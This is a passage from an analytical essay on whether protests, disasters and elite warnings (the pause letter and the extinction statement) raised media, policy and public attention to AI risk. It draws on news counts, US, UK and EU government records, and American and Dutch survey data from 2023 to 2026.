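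In an earlier study of Belgium, *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart counted the demonstrations themselves, covering 25 issues from 1993 to 2000, and tested whether their number and size affected the political agenda. They did, again with the media as an intermediary, but parliament, government and legislation each responded differently. Asking a question in parliament takes little effort and commits nobody to action, so a rise in questions is weaker evidence of influence than a new law.

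Both studies have trouble separating the effects of protests from the effects of the events that prompt them. A factory closure can lead to a demonstration, then newspaper stories, then a parliamentary question. If a study doesn't measure closures, the demonstration will look like the cause of the stories and the question. Looking only at protests that came before the questions doesn't remove this problem, because protesters may react to the same news faster than politicians do.

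### Germany and Britain after Fukushima

Ackva's example of Germany after Fukushima needs a comparison, and Britain is a good one because it also ran nuclear power stations. When an earthquake and tsunami caused the accident on 11 March 2011, Germany had a mass movement against nuclear power dating from the 1970s, while Britain had only small campaign groups.

| | Before the accident | After the accident |
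|---|---|---|
| Germany (mass movement) | Government extended the working lives of reactors in autumn 2010, despite large protests | Government shut the oldest reactors within days, and parliament voted in June to close the rest by 2022 |
| Britain (no comparable movement) | Government planned new reactors | Government ordered a safety review and kept its plans |

Germany's anti-nuclear movement was strong in 2010 but could not stop the extension of reactor lifetimes. The Fukushima accident alone did not change British policy. Only Germany in 2011 had both a movement and an accident, and only there did policy reverse. We would expect this pattern if the effect of an accident depended on the presence of a movement.

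German organisers could also act at once, whereas a new campaign would have needed time to prepare. They had already planned a human chain between Stuttgart and a nearby nuclear plant for 12 March, and tens of thousands of people joined it the day after the tsunami.

The reversal has other possible explanations. A German law of 2002 had already committed the country to giving up nuclear power, so Angela Merkel's government was returning to a recent policy. It also faced an election on 27 March in Baden-Württemberg, a state that her party had governed since 1953 and then lost to a coalition led by the Greens. Britain had no Green party with comparable power. The anti-nuclear movement had helped to create the German Greens, but a campaign group without a party behind it should not expect the same result. These policy outcomes also don't measure how much extra attention the protests of March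 2011 drew when the accident was already front-page news.

### Genetically modified crops after the BSE crisis

European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops grew after the British government announced in March 1996 that BSE, a fatal brain disease in cattle unrelated to genetic modification, had probably spread to people who ate beef. Officials had spent years assuring the public that British beef was safe. GM crops also reached European markets in 1996, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly.

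Campaigners had questioned the safety of genetically modified (GM) organisms since the 1980s, when most of the public had never heard of them. In the late 1990s they expanded their campaigns and tried new tactics, such as blocking ships and dressing as superheroes to occupy the offices of the seed company Monsanto. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33 to 51 percent in Britain, from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece. Major supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals across the European Union.

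Here too, years of campaigning had little visible effect until events gave people a reason to listen. But the evidence is much weaker than for nuclear power, because the campaigns grew at the same time as the events. The arrival of the crops could also explain the opposition on its own, since few shoppers would oppose a food that wasn't yet on sale. The national figures don't clearly support BSE as a cause either, because most cases of the disease were in Britain, yet Greece had the largest rise in opposition of these three countries.

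Americans accepted GM crops with much less resistance than Europeans did, but the United States had neither a BSE crisis in the 1990s nor a protest movement on the European scale, so comparing it with Europe can't show whether the crisis or the protests mattered.

Some activists also destroyed fields of experimental crops, often in secret. They wanted to make trials more expensive. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The attacks were property destruction, not disruption in the sense used here, and any effect they had on the number of trials did not depend on attention.

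The BSE case suggests that an event can help a campaign without involving the technology the campaign opposes. Campaigners could point out that regulators had been wrong about beef and ask why anyone should trust them about soya. An AI campaign could benefit in the same way from a scandal in another industry, if people concluded that companies and officials had hidden a danger.

### How AI differs from these issues

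On the other issues, events and elite statements mostly came from different sources. Members of Congress made statements about droughts, for example, and Clinton about school shootings, but they did not cause those events. With AI, events and statements often come from the same few companies. If a company published an incident report and a statement from its chief executive on the same morning, a regression could not separate their effects on attention.

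AI protests have also been far smaller. The one in October 2023 drew only a few dozen people, whereas the largest marches over guns and nuclear power drew hundreds of thousands. Smidt found that people respond strongly to news about protest. This may hold for small groups too, but reporters have much less reason to cover them. Small groups in the GM campaigns did get into the news, however, by using costumes and occupations.

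European shoppers gave up little when supermarkets removed GM soya, because it offered them no obvious benefit. Many people use AI every day and would miss it, which may make them less willing to support a ban. But using it also constantly reminds them of the subject, so attention could fade more slowly than in Downs's cycle.

AI news also moves faster than climate news. Brulle and colleagues could use quarterly data because concern about the climate changed over years. In 2023, GPT-4 and the pause letter came in one quarter, and Hinton's resignation, the Senate hearing and the extinction statement came in the next. A quarterly index of concern about AI would have only one value for each of these groups of events. Researchers need daily records, like those Smidt had for gun control, to separate the effect of a blockade from that of a product launch three days earlier.

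## News, search and government records

The two most detailed counts of AI news in 2023 show a very large rise in coverage after ChatGPT's release and a smaller one after the pause letter. Both counts end in the last days of May, just as the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction, so they can't show how that statement affected coverage.

### When coverage rose

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is based on 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall. The monthly average rose from 132 articles in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 842 in the six months after it, a little more than sixfold. The abstract reports a tenfold rise, but the paper's own counts give the lower figure.

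Even the sixfold figure may be too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages over older ones. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in their collection date from before ChatGPT, and a hundredfold increase looks more like a gap in the search results than a change in the editors' interests. Forbes, which had the most AI coverage before ChatGPT, is a better guide. Its coverage also grew more than sixfold, while BuzzFeed's only tripled.

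Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, counted 671 British newspaper headlines about AI by month, which is more useful for dating the rise than a comparison of two half-years.

| Month in 2023 | Headlines | AI news that month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 38 | |
| February | 133 | Microsoft and Google announce chatbots |
| March | 127 | GPT-4; the pause letter, at the end of the month |
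| April | 178 | |
| May (to the 30th) | 195 | Hinton's resignation; Senate hearing; extinction statement, on the last day |

The biggest increase came between January and February, well before the letter. March was flat, even though OpenAI released GPT-4 mid-month.

Newspapers then ran 51 more headlines in April than in March. The increase fits the idea that the letter drew attention, because reporters first covered it on 29 March and most headlines about it should fall in April or later. But GPT-4 had come out only two weeks before that first coverage, and on 31 March Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, which made ChatGPT unavailable there for most of April. British reporters therefore had at least three reasons to write about AI, and monthly totals don't show how many of the extra headlines each one produced.

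Only 17 more headlines about AI appeared in May than in April, even though May included a famous resignation and a Senate hearing. Newspapers may have had little space left for more AI stories, as the saturating model would predict. Alternatively, editors may have replaced routine chatbot stories with warnings, in which case attention to AI risk could have risen a lot while attention to AI hardly changed.

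Searches seem to have risen before much of the news coverage did. Ryazanov and colleagues plotted Google searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT" and saw a surge immediately after ChatGPT's release. They describe the increase as several orders of magnitude, but the data can't support that. Google Trends reports searches only on a scale from 0 to 100, and searches for "ChatGPT" have no baseline from before the name existed.

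ChatGPT had over a million users within a few days of its release, but online news about it took off roughly two months after the release, according to the Tow Center's analysis for Columbia Journalism Review. Many people had tried the chatbot, or at least looked it up, before their newspaper covered it much. The lag may be shorter for news about AI in general, because Ryazanov and colleagues' article counts start to climb around the end of November. Even so, the famous people who signed the March and May statements can't have drawn those early users to AI.

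Reporters kept covering chatbots, and six months after ChatGPT's release the subject was getting about as much coverage as Bitcoin had in 2021, when its price peaked. The business channel CNBC ran more stories on ChatGPT than the other stations the Tow Center examined. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society suggested that chatbots drew coverage because a machine that writes has direct implications for journalists' own work. That explanation doesn't involve disasters, famous people or protest.

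### How much of the coverage was about danger

To see how much of this coverage concerned danger, Ryazanov and colleagues also used a program that labels the kind of situation a word describes, which linguists call a semantic frame. For example, "warned" evokes the Warning frame, which includes a speaker and a topic. The program found 420,155 frames in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

Frames related to danger, including crime, deception and weapons, made up 1.76 percent of the total before ChatGPT's release and 2.19 percent after. The share of articles with at least one such frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

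By these figures, coverage of danger grew mainly because coverage of AI grew. Multiplying the monthly article counts by the shares gives about 50 articles a month with a danger frame before the release and about 377 after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, there would still have been about 317 a month after the release, so the change in share accounts for about 60 of the 327 extra articles. Even 60 may be too high, because the average article also mentioned AI more often (11.8 times, up from 8.8), which gave it more chances to include a word about danger.

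However, danger frames can also appear in stories where AI isn't the danger, such as one about police using AI to catch criminals. The researchers therefore had two people read 400 sentences with danger frames, half from before the release and half from after. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds.

Combining this with the frame counts suggests that language presenting AI as a danger rose from about 0.6 to about 1.4 percent of all frames, an increase by a factor of 2.5 rather than by a quarter. By this rough estimate from a small sample, the tone of the coverage changed more than the program's counts alone suggest, although the sixfold growth in volume still mattered more.

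Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift toward danger largely to stories about particular misuses, such as sophisticated email fraud and cheating in exams. The share of danger sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from about 15 to 29 percent. Some of these sentences may have been about extinction, but others mention "AI risks" without explaining what they are.

The Warning frame grew most, tripling its share. Frames for statements and for leaders also became more common, so the articles were quoting people more and mentioning more executives and politicians. These changes would be expected if elite statements had contributed to the coverage of danger, but also if ChatGPT had made reporters look for experts to quote. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it divides the year at ChatGPT's release, which puts GPT-4, the letter, Hinton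 and the Senate hearing all in the same half.

Roe and Perkins classified 37 percent of their headlines as "impending danger", the largest of their six themes. Of the three examples they give, one reports that AI will put a quarter of jobs at risk, one quotes Elon Musk on "annihilation", and one quotes Altman's Senate testimony about "significant harm". Two depend on a famous speaker and only one is about extinction, though the researchers chose them as illustrations. They did not publish the themes by month, so readers can't check whether danger headlines became more common after the letter.

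### How little of it was about extinction

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, come closest to measuring coverage of extinction itself. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to summarise the harms in each article and sort them into categories. The existential category covers extinction, loss of control over AI, and AI that acts against human interests.

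| Articles | Number | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| About AI | 42,853 | 100% |
| Reporting at least one harm or risk | 16,312 | 38% |
| Reporting an existential risk | about 1,180 | about 3% |

About one AI article in 36 mentioned an existential risk. Among articles that reported any harm, 7.24 percent mentioned an existential risk and 25.3 percent mentioned economic risks such as job losses. Counting all AI coverage as attention to existential risk would overstate that attention more than thirtyfold.

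The 3 percent is approximate. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls. When they checked GPT-4o against human coders, it found at least 70 percent of the existential risks the humans had marked, so it probably missed some, and it also put some other harms in the wrong category. Because the figure pools 34 months, it would not show a burst of stories about extinction in June 2023, which is the effect the extinction statement would most likely have had.

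The term "AI safety" is also a poor guide to how much coverage concerns extinction. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared news coverage in six countries using a different set of categories, one of which combines dangerous capabilities with ordinary failures and limitations. That category came up in 20 percent of the American articles. The figure includes both articles about AI annihilating humankind, which right-leaning outlets tended to write, and articles about how easily users could get around ChatGPT's safeguards, which left-leaning outlets tended to write.

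Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to 25 October 2023. They classified 31 as mainly about short-term risks, such as biased policing software, 11 as about long-term or existential risks, and 32 as not about risk. The number of pieces rose from January 2023, and most of the added concern was about short-term risks.

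The pause letter was well placed to have an effect in Sweden, because Max Tegmark, the physicist who initiated it, is Swedish and sometimes appears in the national media as an expert. Yet existential risk remained a minority subject, raised by a handful of people. Academics, alone or with people in industry, wrote 10 of the 11 pieces on it, and one mathematician wrote four. No politician wrote any of them, nor did any academic computer scientist in the sample.

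The Swedish argument about extinction also began before the letter, though the letter may have made it much more prominent. On 18 February 2023, *Göteborgs-Posten* published a piece accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later, the paper ran a reply arguing that scares about AI were hiding the real problems. A researcher on the study had co-written the reply, so her colleagues coded it.

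### Whether attention lasted

British newspaper coverage hadn't clearly begun to fall when Roe and Perkins's count ended in May 2023. In five of the seven groups of newspapers they tracked, that month had the most headlines or tied for the most.

Felix Simon, who studies journalism at Oxford, told the Tow Center that reporting on new technologies usually starts with extravagant promises, moves on to predictions of utopia or apocalypse, and becomes more measured after a few months as interest fades. This resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle, and AI may already have been through it once. Ryazanov and colleagues cite studies that found coverage rising steeply from about 2014 to 2016, and one that found it declining after 2018.

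Interest in the risks seems to have dipped too. Bruinsma and colleagues summarise research by the media scholar Dennis Nguyen, who found that 47 percent of articles focused on AI addressed risks such as surveillance or biased data, but that mentions of risk had decreased by 2020 and 2021. The public had therefore already encountered the idea that AI could be harmful before the wave of 2023, which brought the subject back at a much higher volume and with more about extinction.

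How far attention fell after 2023 is much less certain. Bruinsma and colleagues describe other research which found that news about generative AI spiked around major breakthroughs and policy debates. Pedersen observed that particular news events periodically prompted press coverage of fears about sentient machines or the end of civilisation. This pattern suggests that attention fades between events and returns with the next one. Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached a large audience in 2026, which shows that a warning could still spread widely, but one post isn't enough to establish a trend.

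The best test would be a monthly count of articles about extinction from AI from 2022 to 2026, using the same outlets and search terms. The most informative months would be those without major events or warnings. If coverage in those months stayed well above its 2022 level, the events and warnings of 2023 had a lasting effect on the media agenda, and later campaigners started with more coverage. If it returned to the 2022 level, each new event had to draw attention with little existing coverage to build on.

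### Why the letter and the statement are hard to separate

The extinction statement came ten weeks after the date on the pause letter. Nobody separately measured how much attention the letter was still drawing by then, so it is unclear how much the statement itself drew.

Suppose that the letter initially added 100 stories a week and that coverage in week ten stood 60 stories above its trend. These numbers are illustrations, not data. If the letter's effect faded by a fraction *r* each week, then

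stories due to the statement = 60 − 100(1 − *r*)^10

| Weekly fade in the letter's effect | Stories still due to the letter | Stories due to the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 0 |
| 10% | 35 | 25 |
| 30% | 3 | 57 |

The observed coverage is the same in every row. The statement added nothing if the letter's effect faded by 5 percent a week, but it accounts for nearly all of the extra coverage if the effect faded by 30 percent a week. Someone could therefore credit either organisation by choosing a fade rate that sounds reasonable.

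Research on protests in authoritarian countries suggested that a wave of news typically lasts about three weeks. If the same was true here, little of the letter's effect would have survived until week ten. But the dispute with the letter's critics may have kept it in the news for longer, so it is probably too simple to assume a steady percentage decline.

AI coverage had been rising since January, so researchers would also have to guess how much there would have been without the letter or the statement. If their guess is 20 stories too low, the real excess in week ten is 40 stories, not 60. The statement then accounts for about 5 stories with a 10 percent fade and about 37 with a 30 percent fade. Hinton's resignation and the Senate hearing also came between the letter and the statement, and any coverage they were still drawing would reduce the statement's share further.

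Daily story counts would help separate the documents' effects. If stories about extinction doubled between 29 and 31 May 2023, slowly fading coverage of the letter couldn't explain the jump, whatever the rate of fading. Researchers could also count the stories that mention each document by name. That would show which document reporters were writing about, but not whether they would have written about AI that week anyway.

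A daily count would still not show whether the letter was partly responsible for the attention that the statement drew. The letter may have helped to bring about the statement, by showing that hundreds of experts were willing to be named or by provoking others to try a different wording.

### What US officials cited before ChatGPT

Government records have an advantage over news counts because officials often write down why they are acting. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) examined about 2,300 pages from 63 AI documents, dated 2016 to 2020, that the US federal government had listed as its key strategic documents. The study is a baseline for what American officials treated as important before ChatGPT.

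Schiff recorded every paragraph that referred to any of seven kinds of event. He called five kinds traditional: technical advances, victories at games, adoption by industry and government, geopolitical and military developments, and concerns raised by experts. He called the other two transformative: protests, and scandals or disasters. Nearly 96 percent of the 274 mentions were of traditional events, leaving roughly a dozen mentions of protests, scandals and disasters combined.

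The documents mention few of the incidents that had already occurred, which included wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition software, self-driving car crashes, and protests by technology workers against their employers. They also contain hardly any warnings from well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, although Schiff's scheme would have counted these as traditional. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, came up so rarely as a problem that he left it out of his analysis.

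The documents refer much more often to what AI could do. In a typical passage, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence notes that AI had surpassed people at chess and Go. Unlike a blockade or an open letter, ChatGPT's release therefore resembled the events that American officials were already used to citing.

Schiff acknowledges that his definition of a focusing event is broader than Birkland's, and most of the events he counted would fail Birkland's criteria. He did all the coding himself and studied almost only the executive branch, so a protest that persuaded a member of Congress to hold a hearing would not appear in his data. Agencies may also notice protesters but prefer not to credit them. The finding is strong evidence of what officials were willing to put in a strategy document, but weaker evidence of what influenced them.

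The officials discussed ethics in 57 of the 63 documents but seldom connected it to actual events. This may be one reason why, as Schiff found, broad statements about ethics often failed to become specific policies. He thought that changing the country's attitude to innovation might take years of persuasion, new decision-makers or "even an unprecedented crisis".

### The reasons officials gave in 2023

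In 2023, by contrast, several leaders quoted a warning from experts.

The British government published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March, the day reporters first covered the pause letter, so officials must have written the paper before they could have read the letter. The paper promised light-touch regulation and no immediate legislation. In May, as Roe and Perkins mention, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called for "guardrails" on AI. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed.

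The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction risk six days later. Sunak responded that reports comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war would worry people, and that the government was looking at the matter carefully. On 7 June he announced the summit later held at Bletchley Park. In a speech the week before it opened, he quoted the statement word for word.

This is the clearest case of a government citing an elite statement, but the statement can't have caused a concern that Sunak's office had put in writing six days earlier. The three company heads who met him on 24 May also signed the statement, and that meeting may have mattered more than their signatures. The statement could still have made a summit easier to announce, because Sunak could present the summit as a response to experts rather than his own idea. He didn't give protest as a reason in any of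 these remarks.

**The European Union.** The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter. Bruinsma and colleagues mistakenly write that the Commission moved swiftly to introduce legislation in response to the debate over AI risk, which they introduce with the letter.

The events of 2023 could have influenced changes to the EU's AI Act. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act published a reply to the pause letter. They shared some of its concerns, disagreed with its more alarmist claims, and asked the US president and the head of the European Commission to call a summit on very powerful AI. In June, Parliament's version added duties for companies that build the models behind chatbots. ChatGPT had made such rules more urgent, but national governments had begun drafting provisions on general-purpose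 AI before its release.

In September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to Parliament. She used it to support a new proposal for an international panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. The statement more plausibly influenced that proposal than the Act, which was already nearly complete.

At the White House in July, seven AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments on testing and security. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain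 is an AI, and Reed said the film gave the president more to worry about.

Reed's explanation fits Kingdon's category of a policymaker's own experience. It also concerned what the products did, which Biden could see and hear without relying on a scientist's prediction. However, Reed was telling reporters a good story on the day of the signing, and a picture of the president's dog does not explain an order of that length.

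The reasons officials gave for a policy are evidence of what they thought would justify it to the public. In all three places, they cited products and elite warnings. They were unlikely to cite the small demonstrations of 2023. They were also unlikely to cite incidents, because none as serious as the Hugging Face break-in had happened yet.

### What remained on the policy agenda

AI stayed on the policy agenda after 2023, but lawmakers were usually working on issues other than extinction. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), the researcher Heonuk Ha described a boom in congressional bills on AI, with clusters on innovation, security, data governance and health care. Congress had also just considered a moratorium on state regulation of AI, which passed the House of Representatives but did not become law.

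Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, studied 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022. Some protected consumers, for example by stopping software from rejecting job applicants because of their names, and others promoted economic development. He found that states were more likely to adopt AI legislation under unified Democratic government and less likely when inflation or unemployment rose. Since then, he said, states had mainly been competing to attract data centres.

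The interviewer asked Parinandi whether governments were treating AI as a massive risk, given public talk of extinction and mass unemployment. He said they were treating it as "a fairly normal policy problem", and attributed this to large companies that saw AI as a chance for profit. The heads of some leading AI companies had signed the extinction statement two years earlier. If Parinandi is right, the statement brought the subject into speeches more than it changed what most lawmakers worked on. However, his data end in 2022, and his account of later years is an expert's impression.

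Biden's order did not last either. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. By contrast, the Oil Pollution Act that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill was a statute, so a new president could not have repealed it alone. If a burst of attention leads only to an executive order, its effect on policy can end with the next election.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gave American officials an actual incident to cite, which they had lacked in 2023. In Schiff's scheme it would count as a scandal or disaster, a category almost absent from the documents of 2016 to 2020, so even a few federal strategy documents discussing it would be a change from that baseline.

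The timing of a government measure is poor evidence of its cause. A bill introduced in the autumn of 2026 could be a response to the break-in, the AI company employees' letter on pacing, Coxon's resignation or Amodei's essay. If the bill named the break-in and addressed a weakness it revealed, such as poor isolation of models during tests, that would be better evidence that the break-in influenced it.

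Researchers should also check whether the measure had been drafted before July, since many of the proposals that Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001 had been drafted before the attacks. If an AI bill had already been drafted, the break-in might still explain why it passed, but it would not explain what the bill contains.

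## Surveys of public concern and priority

Coverage of AI grew about sixfold after ChatGPT's release, but Americans' answers to pollsters changed much less. How much they changed depends on the question. Some pollsters ask whether AI could endanger humanity, which measures belief. Others ask whether people feel more worried than hopeful about AI, which measures general concern, including worries as different as lost jobs and cheating in exams. Still others ask how important AI is compared with the economy or health care. These questions measure priority, and they come closest to measuring the public agenda.

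### Belief that AI could endanger humanity

The 61 percent figure in the Center for AI Safety's press release matches a poll that the research company Ipsos conducted for Reuters. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that these respondents believed AI could threaten civilisation. Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023) reported that another 22 percent disagreed and 17 percent were undecided.

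Ipsos finished interviewing on 15 May, the day before Altman testified to the Senate and two weeks before the extinction statement, so neither can explain the result. The pause letter and Hinton's resignation came early enough that they could have influenced it. But without answers to the same question from 2022, nobody can tell how many people would have agreed without those events.

Reuters and Ipsos returned to the subject in 2025 and 2026:

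| Interviews | Respondents | Claim, as news outlets reported it | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 May 2023 | 4,415 adults | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% |
| 13–18 August 2025 | 4,446 adults | AI could risk the future of humankind | 58% |
| 30 September–5 October 2026 | Registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |

The apparent rise between 2025 and 2026 probably comes from comparing different groups of people. The 58 percent, from Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity*, covers all respondents, while the 62 percent covers only registered voters. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, which carries the Reuters story on the October poll, compared only voters and found roughly the same share in both years.

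The fall from 61 to 58 percent is also hard to interpret. With samples this large, a three-point change is slightly more than chance would usually produce. But the wording also changed, and a person can believe that AI might destroy civilisation without believing that it might end the human race.

Even the wording in 2025 and 2026 is in some doubt. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), the company's own account of its August 2025 poll, reported that 67 percent expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people could not control. Government Technology listed that item separately from the one about humankind, whereas the 2026 story combines the two. If Ipsos asked a combined question in 2026, respondents had to accept both parts to agree. More likely, the reporters were paraphrasing, since they treated the two results as the same view.

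With those cautions, the share of respondents who believed AI could risk humankind's future stayed at about six in ten over the year, even though the Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came between the last two polls. The share could have risen, since about a fifth of respondents in 2025 disagreed and about another fifth took neither side.

"Could" covers both small and large chances, though. If the break-in raised someone's estimate of the chance of disaster from one in a hundred to one in two, she might have given the same answer both times. A flat percentage therefore shows that few people changed their answers, but some may still have become more worried.

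### Concern about AI in general

General concern about AI rose in 2023. The Pew Research Center (2023) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who said they were more concerned grew from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent by the start of August 2023.

Over the same eight months, the share who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26 to 33 percent, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 15 to 10 percent. These changes were small compared with the growth in news coverage. People may have a fixed idea of what "a lot" means, or much of the extra coverage may have reached people who were already following the subject.

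When the Pew Research Center (2025) repeated the question in June 2025, 50 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI. Coverage and concern had risen together after ChatGPT's release, but concern rose no further on this measure during two more years of news about AI.

Public concern about AI also extends well beyond extinction. In the 2025 survey, 51 percent were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reported that 77 percent of respondents that August worried that AI could stir up political chaos, and 71 percent that it would put too many people out of work permanently. Both fears were more common than fear for the future of humankind.

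Answers to a different question suggest that concern began rising again in 2025. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that AI use had also risen, and that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs.

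This increase had happened by March 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. Someone comparing a poll from April 2025 with one from autumn 2026 could easily mistake the increase for an effect of the break-in or of the warnings that followed.

### Priority against other issues

Before the November 2026 congressional elections, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. AI came eleventh, with 44 percent calling it very important. The economy came first with 84 percent, followed by the future of democracy with 73 percent.

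The exact rank means little, because abortion, gun policy, AI and the size of government all came within three points of each other. Voters could call any number of the 16 issues very important. The percentages add up to 823, so the average voter gave that answer for about eight issues, and an issue in eleventh place would not be on a typical voter's list.

Among Democratic voters, 54 percent called AI very important, compared with 34 percent of Republican voters. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded from an October 2025 survey that AI was not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists. The gap in how important voters consider AI may be new, or voters may be more divided over its priority than in their attitudes towards it.

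AI looks far more urgent when pollsters ask about it alone. In May 2026, 77 percent of voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In the autumn, about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC, a polling centre that works with the Associated Press, that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

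These answers are compatible with eleventh place, because neither question makes people weigh AI against other issues.

Some of voters' concern about AI is local and has little to do with AI escaping human control. In the Pew survey, 61 percent disliked political leaders who supported building data centres near them, and 8 percent liked such leaders. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in exit polls. Scare stories about AI may have contributed to this opposition, since people who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre. But noise and electricity bills are reason enough to oppose one, and voters angry about them add to AI's importance in a poll even if they haven't thought about extinction.

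Asking whether an issue is a "major factor" also lets voters rate many issues highly. About nine in ten voters gave that answer for the cost of living and for government corruption, according to CBS News (2026). When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

Gallup's October 2026 poll asked voters to rate 11 topics. Its "most important problem" question, which doesn't prompt people with a list, would be the best measure of AI's place on the public agenda, but this poll used a different format. The economy and health care tied for first, with 50 percent of voters calling each extremely important, and climate change came last at 29 percent, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*.

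Climate change suggests that coverage does not reliably make an issue a public priority. After decades of news stories, scientific warnings and very large protests, 66 percent of Democratic voters in the Pew survey called environment and climate policy very important, but only 15 percent of Republican voters did. The partisan gap over AI was much smaller.

None of this shows whether AI has risen or fallen as a priority. Pew compared voters' priorities in 2026 with those before the 2022 elections, but gave no earlier figure for AI. The 2022 figure was probably far below 44 percent, since few voters had used a chatbot by then. If so, AI has become a much higher public priority since 2022, though it is still far from the top.

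### Following the same people through 2023

National polls show how opinion changed overall, but not whether the people who read more news about AI were the ones who changed their minds. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam (2025) came closer to showing this by surveying the same Dutch adults four times between January and October 2023 and collecting 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from newspapers and websites they might have read.

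The researchers expected a moral panic, a period of intense and mostly negative public debate in which people come to see something as a threat. To estimate each person's exposure, they multiplied the number of days a week the person used each outlet by the number of articles on ChatGPT it had published in the previous four weeks, then added up the results for all outlets. A newspaper that had published 20 such articles added 120 to the score of someone who read it six days a week. They then took the logarithm of the total, because a few people had very high scores.

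People with more exposure learned of ChatGPT sooner. Among those who had not heard of it at one survey, the model predicted that 54 percent of people with high exposure (one standard deviation above average) would have heard of it by the next survey, compared with 45 percent of people with low exposure (one standard deviation below average).

The researchers found no sign, however, that people whose newspapers were more negative about ChatGPT came to expect worse effects on society. They measured tone with software that labelled each sentence about ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative. Articles that described ChatGPT in stronger language did not lead readers to expect larger effects either. This is roughly what Zaller's model implies when people receive a message without accepting it.

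Dubèl and colleagues also concluded that, over time, people came to expect ChatGPT to have a smaller effect on society and felt slightly better about it. Their averages for all four surveys suggest a less simple story:

| | Jan–Feb | Mar–Apr | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Size of effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
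| Direction of effect (1 = worse, 7 = better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

The regressions behind their conclusion control for each person's previous answer, so they test whether new answers were higher or lower than the previous ones would predict. Spring answers about the size of the effect were high by this standard because the average had risen sharply since the winter. Later answers look low by comparison, even though the average barely changed after the spring. Between winter and spring, the average respondent came to expect a bigger and worse effect. By the autumn, the average respondent was no longer as pessimistic but still expected a big effect.

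OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and reporters began covering the pause letter at the end of that month. Either or both may have caused the dip, but so may a change in who answered. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered these two questions, and many of those who answered in the spring had not heard of it in the winter. If these newcomers were warier, as they were on Twitter, the average would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing only the people who answered both times would help show whether opinions changed.

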